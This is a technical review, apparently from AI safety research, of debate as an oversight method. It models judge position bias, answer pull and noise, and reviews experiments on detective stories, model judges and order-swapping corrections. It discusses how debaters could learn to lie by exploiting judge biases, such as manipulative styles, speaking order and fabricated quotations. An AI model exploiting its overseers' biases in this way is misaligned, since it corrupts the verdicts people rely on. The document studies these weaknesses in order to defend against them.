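Sometimes a debater has no single best line of argument, because the opponent could prepare for it. Suppose one debater defends a false answer and can hide the flaw in either the data or the calculation. The honest debater has time to check only one. Both decide at the same time, and the log-odds that the honest debater wins are as follows.

| | Flaw in the data | Flaw in the calculation |
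|---|---|---|
| Honest debater checks the data | 2 | −1 |
| Honest debater checks the calculation | −1 | 1 |

If the honest debater always checked the data, the opponent would always hide the flaw in the calculation, and vice versa. In equilibrium, both have to choose at random. Let the honest debater check the data with probability *r*. To keep the opponent from gaining by favouring one hiding place, *r* must give the honest debater the same chance of winning wherever the flaw is:

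*r*σ(2) + (1 − *r*)σ(−1) = *r*σ(−1) + (1 − *r*)σ(1)

The solution is *r* ≈ 0.43. If the honest debater is in a seat with a bonus of 2, the four entries rise to 4, 1, 1 and 3, and *r* rises to about 0.47. In the unfavoured seat, the entries fall to 0, −3, −3 and −1, and *r* falls to about 0.33. A bonus that was constant in probability would have left *r* at 0.43 in both seats.

A position bias in log-odds can therefore change how debaters argue even though it favours neither answer. The effect on honesty is small here. The honest debater wins 53% of the time without the bias and, averaged over the two seats, 52% with it. Shifting the log-odds preserves the order of any two win probabilities, so every equilibrium in which nobody randomises remains an equilibrium. But a debater facing a randomising opponent compares averages of win probabilities, and the shift can change the order of those averages.

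Noise can have this effect too if it enters before the verdict, as in the model where the judge adds a random amount to the total. Doubling the noise halves all four log-odds and moves *r* from 0.43 to 0.41. In a very close contest, it can change who is ahead. With entries of 4, −1, −1 and 0.4, the honest debater wins 49.4% of the time, and doubling the noise raises this to 50.6%. The affine formula for noise is exact only when the judge reverses finished verdicts.

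### When the last word is worth more to some answers

A speaking position is harmless when it gives every answer the same bonus. Kovařík and Carey give an example where the advantage of speaking last depends on the answers, even though the judge updates correctly on each argument. In their "feature debate", an answer is a number between 0 and 1, each argument reveals one fact, and the judge can consider only a limited number of arguments. The debater whose answer is closer to the judge's final belief earns more.

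Suppose the judge ends up at 0.6 if the debater with the higher answer speaks last, and at 0.4 if the debater with the lower answer does. If a coin flip decides the order after the debaters have answered, every answer from 0.4 to 0.6 is equally good. If the truth is 0.5, two honest debaters are in equilibrium, but neither has a reason to prefer 0.5 to 0.42.

If the same debater always speaks last, honest answers are no longer an equilibrium. When the opponent answers 0.5, the last speaker can answer 0.6 and use the final argument to move the judge there. Kovařík and Carey find that the last speaker's best strategy is to answer 0.4 or 0.6 with equal probability, so it never gives the true answer of 0.5. The opponent can use any mixture of answers between 0.4 and 0.6 that averages 0.5.

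In this game, the advantage of speaking last equals the distance between the two answers. The last speaker can therefore increase its advantage by moving its answer away from the truth, which would not be possible if the advantage were constant. The same problem arises with any bonus that debaters can obtain by changing what they say, such as a bonus for long speeches.

### An answer pull

A debater can always get the bonus *δ* for a favoured falsehood by defending it. Ignoring seat effects, the log-odds that the true answer beats a false one are the margin *m* minus *δ*, so honest play is an equilibrium only if *m* is at least *δ*. With a margin of 1 and a bonus of 0.5, the true answer wins 62% of the time and honesty is the best strategy. With the same margin and a bonus of 1.5, it wins 38% of the time, and a debater facing an honest opponent does better by lying.

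Kovařík and Carey leave open how far a judge can depart from the ideal before debate fails, and suggest measuring how much the payoffs can change before a different player wins. For two answers, *m* is that amount in log-odds. As *δ* rises past *m*, the equilibrium switches abruptly from both debaters telling the truth to neither telling it. A designer who measured only the judge's accuracy would see it fall only from just above 50% to just below.

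The condition has to hold for every false answer the debaters may give. Suppose a question has nine false answers, each with a margin of 1 against it. The judge has no pull toward eight of them and a pull of 1.5 toward the ninth. A debater who picked a false answer at random would win only 31% of the time against an honest opponent, which would look reassuring in a test, but a debater who picked the ninth would win 62% of the time.

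A judge's errors may favor the answer that nobody can know. Irving and colleagues want judges to reward debaters who admit ignorance and can show that it is justified, since otherwise debaters would guess confidently on hard questions. They also warn that debate is useless if the best strategy is to argue that nothing is ever certain. A judge who finds such arguments too persuasive is biased toward an answer that debaters can give to almost every question.

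If the answers are numbers, some false answers are so close to the truth that the margin against them is nearly zero. Any bias in the judge then moves the equilibrium, though a small bias moves it only slightly. Kovařík and Carey show that when arguments provide independent evidence, the only equilibrium is for both debaters to state the probability that the judge will believe at the end. Suppose a judge with correct starting beliefs would finish at log-odds of 1, or 73%. If the judge's starting belief is too low by 0.1 in log-odds, both debaters will answer 71%, and if it is too low by 1.5, they will answer 38%.

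Win rates don't show whether debaters have switched to a false answer, because two debaters who defend the same falsehood each win half the time, as two honest debaters do.

With more than two answers, the debaters may not settle on one. Suppose the true answer beats falsehood A 70% of the time, A beats falsehood B 70% of the time, and B beats the true answer 70% of the time. In equilibrium, each debater gives each answer a third of the time, as in rock–paper–scissors. Such a cycle can arise only if the judge's error depends on which two answers are being compared. If the judge gave each answer a fixed score and compared the scores, the highest-scoring answer would beat all the others.

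Better debate rules can raise *m*, but they still rely on the judge at some point. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) proposes a protocol in which one debater, Alice, supports a claim with sub-claims. The other, Bob, either objects that her conclusion depends too heavily on individual sub-claims or picks one to examine further. Suppose Alice says that two thirds of the papers in a field support a claim, when only a minority do. Then she has wrongly counted at least a sixth of all the papers as support. That is at least a quarter of the papers she counted, so Bob has at least a one-in-four chance of finding a false sub-claim by checking one of them at random. The process continues until a person judges a single small statement.

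In this protocol, honesty is a dominant strategy: it is best whatever the opponent does. An earlier protocol guaranteed only that, for any given lie, Bob has some strategy that defeats it, which Li and colleagues expect to be harder to train. But their proof that honesty is dominant treats human judgment as an oracle whose answers define what is correct. If a person reliably rejects one true sub-claim, Bob can steer the debate to it and Alice will lose despite being honest. The rule against sensitive arguments doesn't prevent this, because Bob needs only one such sub-claim. UK AISI proposes a different rule for cases where nobody knows where the errors are.

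### Debaters who can't choose

When the experimenter assigns the answers, the honest debater chooses only how to argue, and a better argument still wins more often. With a pull of 1.5 toward the false answer, raising the margin from 0 to 1 increases the honest debater's chance of winning from 18% to 38%. This 20-point gain is almost as large as the 23-point gain with an unbiased judge. It takes a very strong pull to nearly remove the incentive, and at a pull of 4 the same improvement adds 3 points.

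Both debaters may therefore learn to argue as well as they can while the judge usually picks the wrong side. This is a success if the aim is to train good debaters, but a failure if somebody uses the verdict to decide what is true or reward another model. When the debaters have to mix their tactics, an answer pull can also change the mixture, because in a single debate it has the same effect as a bad seat. In the hidden-flaw example, a pull of 2 toward the false answer would lead the honest debater to check the data 33% of the time instead of 43%.

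### Effort, unfamiliar judges and many questions

These derivations leave out the effort of finding an argument. Suppose that finding a sound argument takes effort that lowers a debater's payoff by the equivalent of 15 percentage points of win rate, while making up a false one takes none. If honesty wins 80% of the time and lying wins 60%, honesty is still the better strategy, at 65 against 60. Noise with ε = 0.2 changes the win rates to 68% and 56%. Honesty would still be better if effort didn't matter, but subtracting 15 points leaves it at 53, so lying is now the better strategy. A position bias can have the same effect, because it also shrinks the gap between the win rates.

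Developers often include a penalty of this kind in training, based on how far the model moves from its original behaviour, as measured by KL divergence. If the model originally tells the truth half the time and the penalty has weight τ, training ideally ends when the log-odds that it tells the truth equal its advantage from honesty divided by τ. For a judge who picks the true answer 70% of the time and a τ of 0.05, the advantage is 0.2 and the model ends up honest 98% of the time. This falls to 92% when ε is 0.2, and to 60% when ε is 0.45. Gupta and Joshi likewise conclude that random errors can lower final accuracy under such a penalty.

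Debaters may also not know which judge they will face. Suppose the margin *m* is 1, a quarter of the judges have a pull of 4 toward a false answer, and the rest have none. A debater who knew they had a biased judge would defend the falsehood and win 95% of the time against an honest opponent. A debater who knows only the proportions should tell the truth, because the true answer wins 56% of the time overall. The average log-odds are zero, since the average pull is also 1, but the debater's reward depends on the average probability of winning. Keeping the judge's identity secret can therefore protect honesty, as long as most of the possible judges don't share the same pull.

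Finally, each derivation concerns a single question, but a model learns from thousands. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which a checker rewarded wrong answers and punished right ones on 40% of mathematics questions. Qwen2.5-7B still improved from 4.8% to 72.0% on a standard test, compared with 75.9% when trained with correct marks. If each question were a separate game, the model should have learned to answer that 40% wrongly. It presumably couldn't tell which questions had reversed marks, so it learned what was rewarded on most of them.

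The protection was unreliable. The models learned nothing when the checker reversed the marks on 50% of questions, and Llama-3.1-8B collapsed at 30%. The questions with reversed marks also shared no pattern that a model could learn to recognise, whereas a human judge's errors are more likely to follow one, such as a preference for familiar answers.

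## Order, position and style effects measured on debate judges

The damage a bias does depends on its size relative to the margin, and both have to be measured in experiments. Most experiments so far used prompted debaters that were not trained against the judge, so they measure the biases a judge starts with, before training could teach debaters to exploit them.

### Sixty-eight debates about four detective stories

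The most detailed recent test on people is the detective-story experiment in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*. The researchers took four short mysteries with known solutions and had two language models accuse different suspects, one guilty and one innocent. Each side first described the facts without accusing anyone, then argued its accusation, and finally rebutted the other side. Neither could invent facts. The judges never saw the story and had to pick the side accusing the real culprit.

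Each story had one plain debate. The researchers then rewrote one side's argument and rebuttal in one of four styles meant to exploit a known weakness in human judgment:

- Anchoring: the speaker keeps returning to the facts in its own opening and builds everything else around them.
- Fallacies: the speaker uses a faulty form of reasoning, such as a false dilemma or a straw man.
- Jargon: the speaker describes ordinary facts in legal or forensic language.
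- Verbosity: the speaker argues at greater length and adds a further supporting reason.

Each style had two versions for each side, which made 16 rewritten debates per story and 68 debates in all. The true side received each style as often as the false side, so the effect of style can be separated from the effect of being right.

The researchers recruited 400 people online to judge one debate each, with a $0.50 bonus for a correct verdict. They excluded 29 people who read implausibly fast and two who could not say what the story was about. The remaining 369 people included 297 who had judged a rewritten debate and 72 who had judged a plain one.

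Judges chose the first speaker 67% of the time when the first speaker had the rewritten speeches, and 50% of the time when the opponent had them. The paper reports half of this gap, a shift of 8.6 percentage points toward the manipulated side (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). Moving the style from one side to the other therefore changes the first speaker's win rate by about 17 points. The style raised the log-odds of winning by about 0.37 for whichever side used it.

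That matters because the true side had no comfortable margin. Judges were right about 51% of the time in both the plain and the rewritten debates. Accuracy didn't change because the styles helped the true side as often as the false one, so measuring accuracy alone would have missed the bias.

In the plain debates, 71% of judges chose the first speaker, slightly more than when the first speaker used a manipulative style. Only 72 people saw a plain debate, so this figure could easily be ten points off in either direction. Still, the evidence for the shift comes from comparing the two manipulated conditions with each other, and the experiment doesn't show that a first speaker gains anything by switching from plain argument to a manipulative style.

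### What the single styles show

The estimated shifts were 7.1 points for fallacies, 7.2 for jargon, 9.2 for anchoring and 11.1 for verbosity. None was statistically significant on its own. Verbosity came closest, with an interval from −0.8 to 22.3. The results showed no sign that the four effects differed in size.

These null results are weak evidence because each style had only 72 to 76 judges. If a style's true effect were 8.6 points, a group of that size would give a significant result only about a third of the time. The data are compatible with all four styles having equal effects, but also with one style having no effect.

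Some styles are also clearer cases of bias than others. The verbose speeches contained an extra reason with its own facts, so a judge who found them more convincing may have been responding to evidence. In that case, the margin *m* changed and the judge made no error. Fallacies and jargon are better tests of bias because the rewritten speeches used the same facts as the plain ones. Their estimates were the smallest, though the difference is well within the margin of error.

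A more serious problem with treating the result as a test of debate is that no opponent could object to a false dilemma or point out that the jargon added nothing. The debaters replied to a fixed outline of the opposing case without seeing its wording, and when the researchers rewrote one side's speeches, they left the other side's unchanged. Irving and colleagues' hope for debate depends on opponents making such replies. The shift might be smaller in a live debate.

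### Debates chosen because they moved a model

Before any person saw the debates, six language models judged them: Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, GPT-4.1 Mini and GPT-5.4. The researchers kept a rewritten debate only if at least one model changed its verdict toward the manipulated side and none changed in the other direction. Otherwise they generated and tested a new version.

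The 8.6 points measure the effect on people of speeches selected because they had already shifted a model's judgments. Unscreened jargon or padding would probably have less effect. The human result still isn't circular, because no human verdicts were used to select the speeches. The selected speeches may be more relevant if the concern is debaters who can practise on a model judge.

The model verdicts can't serve as a measurement in the same way. By a count of the published results, 97 of the 384 verdicts on rewritten debates differ from the same model's verdict on the plain debate, and all 97 moved toward the manipulated side. The filter guarantees that direction, so it isn't evidence of a strong bias. Models that changed their verdicts at random would have produced the same one-sided pattern, because the researchers would have discarded every debate in which a verdict moved the other way.

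### Judges who noticed the style

After giving a verdict, the judges answered questions about biased arguing. Among those who had read a rewritten debate, 55% reported noticing some, compared with 49% of those who had read a plain debate, which contained none. Only 30% of the judges who read rewritten debates could name the manipulated side, and 11% could name the style.

Judges who correctly named the manipulated side had voted for it 48% of the time, compared with 63% for the other judges. The paper suggests that people who recognise a manipulative style may discount it. But the judges voted first, and voting against a side may have made them more willing to call it biased. Those who named the manipulated side correctly were about as accurate as the rest (52% against 51%). This is expected when the true side uses the style half the time, because discounting the style then favours the false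 side as often as the true side.

Judges who rated their confidence at 6 or 7 out of 7 were right less than half the time. People who said they knew detective stories and puzzles well were right 42% of the time, compared with 58% for those who didn't, but this was one of many comparisons and only just reached statistical significance.

### The first speaker's advantage

Speaking order seemed to matter more than any style. Across all the debates, judges were right 63% of the time when the true side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. In the plain debates the gap was wider, at 75% and 32%.

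These two percentages correspond to log-odds of 1.10 and −0.75. Half their sum, 0.17, is the margin *m* minus any answer pull. Half their difference, 0.93, is the position term *b*. On this reading, speaking first had more than five times the effect of everything in the debate that favoured the truth.

The rewritten debates give a much smaller effect. The published counts imply that judges were right about 61% and 43% of the time in these debates, which makes *b* about 0.35. Rewriting the later speeches seems unlikely to remove more than half of a first speaker's advantage, so the larger figure, which comes from 72 people, is probably too high. However, chance could just barely explain the whole difference.

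### Four stories, two in each order

According to an appendix to the paper, the balanced design makes it possible to estimate position effects "without confounding". This is true for the manipulated styles, which appeared on both sides of every story, but not for the truth, because, as noted earlier, each story had only one speaking order.

For each story, the table shows how often judges were right and how many of the six models were right on the plain debate. The judge figures include only the 242 judges whose written explanations the researchers coded.

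| Story | True side spoke | People right | Models right |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Our Quarterback Is Missing* | First | 72% | 3 of 6 |
| *The Diamond Necklace* | First | 66% | 2 of 6 |
| *The Mystery of the Leprechaun's Trophy* | Second | 51% | 5 of 6 |
| *The Missing Briefcase* | Second | 29% | 3 of 6 |

If each story has its own margin and all four share one position term, there are five unknowns and only four human accuracies to estimate them from, so adding more judges would not determine the position term. The accuracies fit perfectly with a position term of zero and margins of 0.94, 0.66, 0.04 and −0.90, but also with a position term of 0.93 and margins of 0.01, −0.27, 0.97 and 0.03.

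The reported significance of the order effect (*p* < 0.001) depends on counting each of the 369 judges as a separate test of speaking order, but the four stories are the better unit for this question. If order had no effect and the researchers had assigned stories to orders at random, there would be a one-in-six chance that the two easiest stories both had the true side first.

Accuracy can also differ between stories by as much as the supposed effect. The true side spoke second in both the trophy and the briefcase stories, yet accuracy on them differs by 22 points, the same as the gap between 63% and 41%.

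The 56 judges who relied on physical evidence in their explanations were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for everyone else. But 53 of the 56 had read the quarterback or the necklace story. The other two stories may have offered fewer usable physical clues, which would have made them harder for reasons unrelated to who spoke first.

The model verdicts are weak evidence that people really do prefer the first speaker. On the plain debates, the models were right in 5 of 12 verdicts when the true side spoke first and in 8 of 12 when it spoke second. If the first two stories were simply easier, the models would probably have done better on them too. However, there are only 24 verdicts, and the models may have a preference of their own, since they chose the second speaker 15 times.

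The paper also reports that judges sided with the manipulated debater 67% of the time when that debater spoke first and 50% when it spoke second. This difference is the general preference for the first speaker counted in another way, so it is not independent evidence of an order effect. It would also appear if the innocent suspect was unusually tempting to blame in the two stories where that suspect's accuser went first.

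The innocent suspects may have been tempting, because for each story the researchers picked the one whom readers of a mystery website had most often suspected. In the necklace story, this was a colonel whose baggy suit had large pockets. Thirteen judges based their verdict mainly on who had the opportunity to take the necklace, and only two of them were right. Many of the thirteen focused on the pockets and overlooked the marks that the thief's heels had left in the carpet. The colonel has the pockets whichever side speaks first, so this mistake looks more like an answer pull than a position bias.

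### Position, length and confidence in model judges

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) contains an earlier catalogue of biases in model judges. Two debaters who had read a science-fiction story argued for different answers to a question about it, while the judge saw only the debate. With the strongest debaters, the best model judge was right 76% of the time and human judges 88%. The debaters wrote each round's speeches simultaneously, so neither spoke first, and position here means which answer the judge saw as "A" and which as "B".

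Position bias depended heavily on the judge. GPT-3.5-Turbo showed much more of it than GPT-4-Turbo or people did on the same 47 questions. Khan and colleagues also tried GPT-4-Base, which lacks the later training that turns the model into an assistant, and found that it always chose A. People's position bias was larger when they answered without a debate, as a constant *b* predicts when the margin is near zero.

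When exchanging A and B reversed a verdict, Khan and colleagues expected GPT-4-Turbo to have been unsure in the first place, with a confidence near 50%. On average it was indeed less confident in these cases. But they also report 25% of cases in which the model stayed more than 98% confident while reversing its decision. (Their wording leaves open whether this is a quarter of all cases or of the reversed ones.)

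A confidence of 98% is a log-odds of 3.9. For the total to be above 3.9 in one order and below −3.9 in the other, *b* must be more than 3.9, which would outweigh almost any argument. The true value of *b* may be smaller, because the same model was overconfident in general. Its stated probabilities are therefore a poor guide to how often it would change its verdict, but they do show that swapping the labels can reverse a confident verdict.

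Khan and colleagues tested whether judges prefer longer speeches by running a tournament in which they asked debaters for speeches of 100, 200 or 300 words. They scored the debaters with Elo ratings, which rank players by whom they beat. With GPT-4-Turbo as the judge, longer speeches earned higher ratings. They ran the test because one of their methods for improving arguments also made them longer, and they couldn't tell whether the improvement or the extra length was winning debates. They later kept every speech below 150 words. Longer speeches can also hold more evidence, so part of the higher rating may have been deserved. Norman and colleagues found almost no length effect in 2026, which suggests that the preference has since weakened.

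Another weakness in the catalogue, which favours liars more directly, is that judges sometimes believed unverified quotations despite instructions not to. The debaters could quote the story, and a tool marked each quotation as verified or unverified. Either side can make up a quotation, but the side defending a false answer has more need to. A separate comparison supports this, since free text evidently helped the wrong side more. Judges were most accurate when shown only quotations, less accurate with both quotations and arguments, and least accurate with only arguments.

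Khan and colleagues had GPT-4-Turbo judge the same debates repeatedly and took the majority verdict. Using three votes removed 19% of the errors, and using more than three brought no further reduction. About four in five errors were therefore ones the judge tended to repeat rather than noise.

The debaters may have made the judges look better than they were. Models assigned to the wrong answer often conceded, which Khan and colleagues call a self-defeating bias. They reduced it by changing the prompts and choosing false answers that were easier to defend. Any bias that remained added to the measured advantage of the correct answer, and it might disappear in debaters trained to win.

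### Lists, labels and the last word

The debate.org experiments by Liu and colleagues also measured the effects of listing order, labels and speaking last. Their test set had 1,300 debates, balanced so that each side spoke last equally often and won the audience's vote equally often. The set has no ground-truth answers, so it can show whether judges prefer a position or label, but not whether they favor false claims.

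The table's first three rows count the debates whose verdict changed under each of the two models, and the last row gives the share of debates that the final speaker won when the labels were A and B.

| Change or measure | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Listing the two candidates in random order instead of always Pro first | 111 to 221 | 48 to 74 |
| Exchanging the labels A and B | 237 | 40 |
| Exchanging the labels 1 and −1 | 589 | 177 |
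| Debates won by the last speaker | 64% | 55% |

Both models favoured the candidate listed second in the prompt. The ranges cover four sets of labels. Randomising the order leaves about half of the debates in their original order, so swapping the order in every debate would probably change about twice as many verdicts as the first row shows.

Both models also preferred the label B to A and the label −1 to 1. With the number labels, GPT-3.5 changed its verdict in almost half of the debates. It showed hardly any preference between M and N. Since M and N are also neighbours in the alphabet, Liu and colleagues concluded that the preference for B over A comes from how people usually use those letters, to label a first and a second item.

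The last speaker's advantage in log-odds was about 0.56 for GPT-3.5 and 0.20 for GPT-4. Because these figures average over easy and close debates, they understate the advantage within a single close debate. They also exclude any bias toward the last speaker that the models shared with the audience.

Most of these effects were smaller in GPT-4 than in GPT-3.5. When the researchers asked for the loser instead of the winner, GPT-3.5's agreement with the audience fell from 82% to 38%, worse than guessing, while GPT-4's stayed at 81%.

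The exception was swapping the labels "Pro" and "Con", which changed 587 of GPT-4's verdicts and 445 of GPT-3.5's. After the swap, the side arguing in favour is called "Con", so the labels contradict the speeches. This may have affected GPT-4 more because its verdicts depended more on what the speakers said.

GPT-3.5 leaned toward Pro, as described earlier, but GPT-4 leaned toward Con under the same conditions. A correction designed for GPT-3.5's bias would therefore have increased GPT-4's bias if applied to it.

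### The side that opposes the motion

A lean toward Con may have appeared again a year later, on a larger scale. *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win* (Prasad and Nguyen, 2025) reports 60 debates between ten language models on six policy motions. A jury of six model judges, two copies each of three models, decided the winners, and the side opposing the motion won 71.7% of the debates.

Several simple explanations don't work. The schedule gave the models a balanced mix of roles and opponents, so stronger debaters were not concentrated on one side. The opposition also didn't get to answer last, because neither side could see the other's speech from the current round while writing its own. The researchers had also reworded the motions to give both sides an explicit burden of proof.

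The judges may have leaned toward rejecting proposals, or these motions may have been easier to attack than to defend. With only six motions and no correct answers, the experiment can't distinguish a judge's bias from a real difference in the arguments. Prasad and Nguyen call the result unexplained. Their main findings concern the debaters' overconfidence and don't depend on the jury.

The judges often disagreed. Only 38.3% of the verdicts were unanimous, and in 7 of the 60 debates the jury split three to three, so the judges' stated confidence decided the verdict. Voting didn't cancel the opposition's advantage, because it removes only the errors that differ between judges.

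### A panel that order hardly moved

Some later measured effects are much smaller. *Debate-to-Detect* (Han, Zheng and Tang, 2025) used debates between copies of GPT-4o to decide whether news items were real or fake. Five GPT-4o judges each divided seven points between the two sides for one quality, such as factual accuracy or clarity. The side with more of the 35 points won.

The researchers took 100 fake and 100 real items and reversed which side spoke first. The verdict changed on 7 of the fake items and 5 of the real ones. Renaming the sides from "Affirmative" and "Negative" to "Supporter" and "Skeptic" changed the verdict on 5 fake and 4 real items. The new names aren't neutral either, so this test compares two pairs of loaded labels. In every case where the verdict changed, the score had moved by no more than 5 points, so these were all close debates. A small, constant shift in score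 due to speaking position would have this effect.

Even these small numbers may overstate the bias. The debaters wrote their speeches with some randomness, and Han and colleagues don't report rerunning the debates in the same order, so some of the 12 changes might have happened even if the order had stayed the same. The improvement also may not be due to GPT-4o alone, since the panel had five judges with separate tasks, and scoring on a points scale may be less sensitive to order than naming a winner.

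The method was right on about 82% of the items in the full dataset and wrong on about 18%. A verdict that changes with the speaking order is wrong in exactly one of the two orders, so 12 changes in 200 items account for an average of 3 percentage points of error. If the 200 items are typical, the panel would be wrong on about 15% of items whichever side spoke first.

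## What swapping and randomizing cancel, and what they leave

When a judge favors one seat, experimenters can have each side argue from both seats, or at least give each side an equal chance of the favored one. The several ways of doing this each remove a different part of the log-odds *m* + *s*·*b* − *δ*.

| Device | What it removes | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Random order | Any lasting link between *b* and one answer | *b* in each single verdict, and *δ* |
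| Judging both orders and averaging | The same link, within every debate | A result closer to 50%, and *δ* |
| Counting only agreeing verdicts | *b*, in the debates that get a verdict | Undecided debates, and *δ* |
| Speaking-order swap | The average advantage of going first | Differences in *m* between the two debates, and *δ* |
| Simultaneous speeches | One side's unanswered last word | *b* for printed order and labels, and *δ* |
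| Assignment swap | *m* − *δ*, when comparing debaters | *m* − *δ*, when deciding the question |

The answer pull *δ* appears in every row of the last column, because the pull stays with its answer wherever the answer goes.

### A random seat

Suppose a judge has a margin *m* of 1, a position term *b* of 1.5 and no answer pull. The true answer wins 92% of the time in the favored seat and 38% in the other. If the false answer always had the favored seat, the true answer would win only 38% of its debates, and debaters would learn to lie even though the judge has no preference for any answer. Assigning seats by coin toss prevents this, because the true answer then has a 65% chance of winning before the toss.

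This is fair to both answers, but it falls short of the 73% that an unbiased judge would give. The good seat adds 19 percentage points and the bad seat subtracts 35, because an answer that already wins most of its debates has little left to gain. The incentive to be honest also shrinks, since lying against an honest opponent lowers a debater's win rate by 15 points instead of 23, but it doesn't reverse as long as *m* is larger than *δ*.

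Speaking order has to be randomized separately for each debate. Balancing the orders only in total isn't enough, as the detective stories in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* illustrate, because each story had only one speaking order. Chance can also give one side the favored position too often. *DIAL* (2026), which combines verdicts from several model judges with a smaller number from humans, tested the effect of such an imbalance. It added artificial judges that picked the first response 90% of the time, regardless of content. Methods that ignored order did worse as the display order became more lopsided and as the number of these judges grew. A method that estimated each judge's position effect remained stable.

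### Two readings of the same debate

Khan and colleagues had their model judges judge every debate twice, once with the transcript as written and once with the two debaters exchanged. They warned that accuracy might otherwise look better than it was. Kenton and colleagues learned from them privately that their single-order setting had always put the correct answer first. In that setting, the judge in our example would have scored 92% accuracy instead of 65%.

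When Kenton and colleagues tried both orders, they found no significant difference in average accuracy and a minor reduction in variance. The model predicts this. Their single-order setting already placed the correct answer at random, and a random order has the same average as both orders together. The second reading helps by reducing variance. In our example, if the noise in the two readings is independent, judging both orders cuts the variance of a debater's reward to about a third of its value with one random order. Two readings in separately randomized orders would only halve it.

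If the judge states probabilities, averaging their log-odds can recover the full 73%. The plain average of 92% and 38% is 65%, but their log-odds are 2.5 and −0.5, which average to 1, the log-odds of an unbiased judge. This works only if the stated probabilities are calibrated, and model judges tend to be overconfident. If a judge gives an answer 99.99% in one order and 2% in the other, the plain average is 51%, but averaging the log-odds gives 93% despite the contradiction, because this method gives the most weight to the most extreme probability, which may only be the most overconfident one.

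A safer version estimates *b* from many pairs and then subtracts it. Zhang and colleagues' equations do this separately for each judge. On a dataset of summaries, all three judges they modelled together preferred the second response, with *b* in our notation about 0.2 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, 1.1 for GPT-4o-mini and 4.7 for Claude Haiku 4.5. In *DIAL*, even the direction of the bias varied between judges, so each judge needs its own correction. With a *b* of 4.7 and a margin of 1, averaging the two verdicts would give the true answer a 51% chance and lose almost all the information in the arguments.

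Averaging also requires the judge to return a usable verdict in both orders. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026) compared judging in one order with averaging over both for 18 judges, and one of them, Qwen3.6, seemed to get significantly worse with averaging. This was because the model had been right about 67 pairs in the first order but returned no usable verdict on them in the second, and the scoring counted these as errors.

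Some comparisons don't need a second reading. Khan and colleagues strengthened their debaters by generating up to 32 versions of a speech and keeping the one a model rated most persuasive. The model saw each version in the same seat, opposite the same dummy reply, so a constant *b* can't change which one it rates highest.

### Counting only the verdicts that agree

A stricter rule accepts a verdict only if the judge picks the same answer in both orders. *Rehearse* (2026) calls this "strict consensus" and reports its coverage, the share of cases that get a verdict, and its selective accuracy, the share of those verdicts that are right.

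Suppose the two readings of our example are independent draws. The true answer wins both with probability 0.92 × 0.38, or 35%, and the false answer wins both with probability 0.08 × 0.62, or 5%. The rule therefore decides 40% of cases, and 88% of its decisions are right. The position term has no effect on the 88%. Among agreeing verdicts, the odds in favour of the true answer are

e^(*m* + *b*) × e^(*m* − *b*) = e^(2*m*)

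so *b* cancels exactly and selective accuracy is σ(2*m*). The cost of the bias is in coverage. An unbiased judge with the same margin would decide 61% of cases, and a judge with a *b* of 4.7 would decide only 3%.

The rise from 73% to 88% comes from having two independent readings, not from removing the bias. An unbiased judge who read the debate twice in the *same* order would also reach 88%. If *b* is larger than *m*, a judge without noise contradicts itself every time and the rule decides nothing. If *b* is smaller, this judge is always right in either order, so the second reading doesn't improve its accuracy.

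*Do MLLM Judges Judge the Edit?* (2026), a study of models that judge edited images, says the agreement rule "filters rather than resolves" the instability. One judge, Qwen3.5, reversed 60.9% of its verdicts when the researchers swapped the images, compared with 10.5% when they repeated the same request. The rule would discard every verdict that reversed after the swap. If the judge picks a winner in one order and calls a tie in the other, a more lenient version of the rule keeps the winner.

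The discarded cases also tend to be the close ones, so the judge's accuracy on the rest overstates its accuracy on all questions. A judge's score can therefore vary greatly with the scoring rule. *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* (2025) uses "consistent accuracy", which counts the judge as correct only if it is right in both orders. The judge in our example has an average accuracy of 65%, a selective accuracy of 88% and a consistent accuracy of 35%. Without the position bias, its average accuracy would be 73% and its consistent accuracy 53%, while its selective accuracy would still be 88%.

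### Scoring a reversal as a tie

Training needs a reward for every case, so discarding the reversed verdicts is wasteful. De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026), in *Consistency Is Not Validity*, score them as ties instead. For each moral dilemma, taken from a classic novel, their model wrote eight arguments and then judged all 28 pairs of them in both orders, making 56 judgments.

If a tie is worth half a win, a debater's expected score is the chance of winning both readings plus half the chance of a split. This equals the average of the two win rates, which is 65% in our example. Scoring reversals as ties therefore gives debaters the same incentive as averaging. (De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues estimate a strength for each argument with a formula that allows for ties, instead of adding up points, so the equality holds only roughly in their case.)

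Reversals are also worth reporting. *What Proves You Wrong* (2026), which compares research ideas written by language models, lists order-sensitive pairs separately because an average would hide that the judge couldn't decide them. It also counts each pair as one observation. The two readings of a pair share the same arguments even if their noise is independent, so counting them separately would make the sample look twice as large as it is.

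### Consistent and wrong

With no position bias and an answer pull of 1.5, *m* − *δ* is −0.5 and a single reading is right 38% of the time. Two readings are both right 14% of the time and both wrong 39% of the time, so the agreement rule decides 53% of cases and gets 27% of those right. The rule doubles the log-odds of a correct decision whether they are positive or negative, and here they go from −0.5 to −1. Four unanimous readings would be right only 12% of the time. Restoring the position bias of 1.5 leaves selective accuracy at 27% but lowers coverage to 32%.

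Consistency across orders is therefore not evidence of correctness by itself. It can raise our confidence in a verdict only if we already have reason to think the judge leans toward the truth on that question.

In *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026), four model judges compared pairs of responses from JudgeBench, a benchmark that supplies a reference verdict for each pair. When a judge chose the same response in both orders, it agreed with the reference on only 60–69% of pairs, so 31–40% of these stable verdicts were wrong by the benchmark's standard. Some of these errors may be random mistakes that occurred in both orders, but swapping the order did not reveal them. On pairs where the verdict reversed, the judges' first verdicts were right 47–51% of the time. We can learn little about the judges from this second range, because one of the two verdicts must be right whenever they differ, so we should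 expect about half.

De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues compared two judges of different sizes on 15,000 pairs of arguments that people had rated. The smaller model left 33.5% of the pairs undecided and the larger one 10.7%. On the pairs they decided, the smaller model picked the argument people preferred 78.5% of the time and the larger one 80.4%. We would expect this pattern if the larger model differed mainly in having a smaller *b*, but the comparison is rough because the two models decided different sets of pairs.

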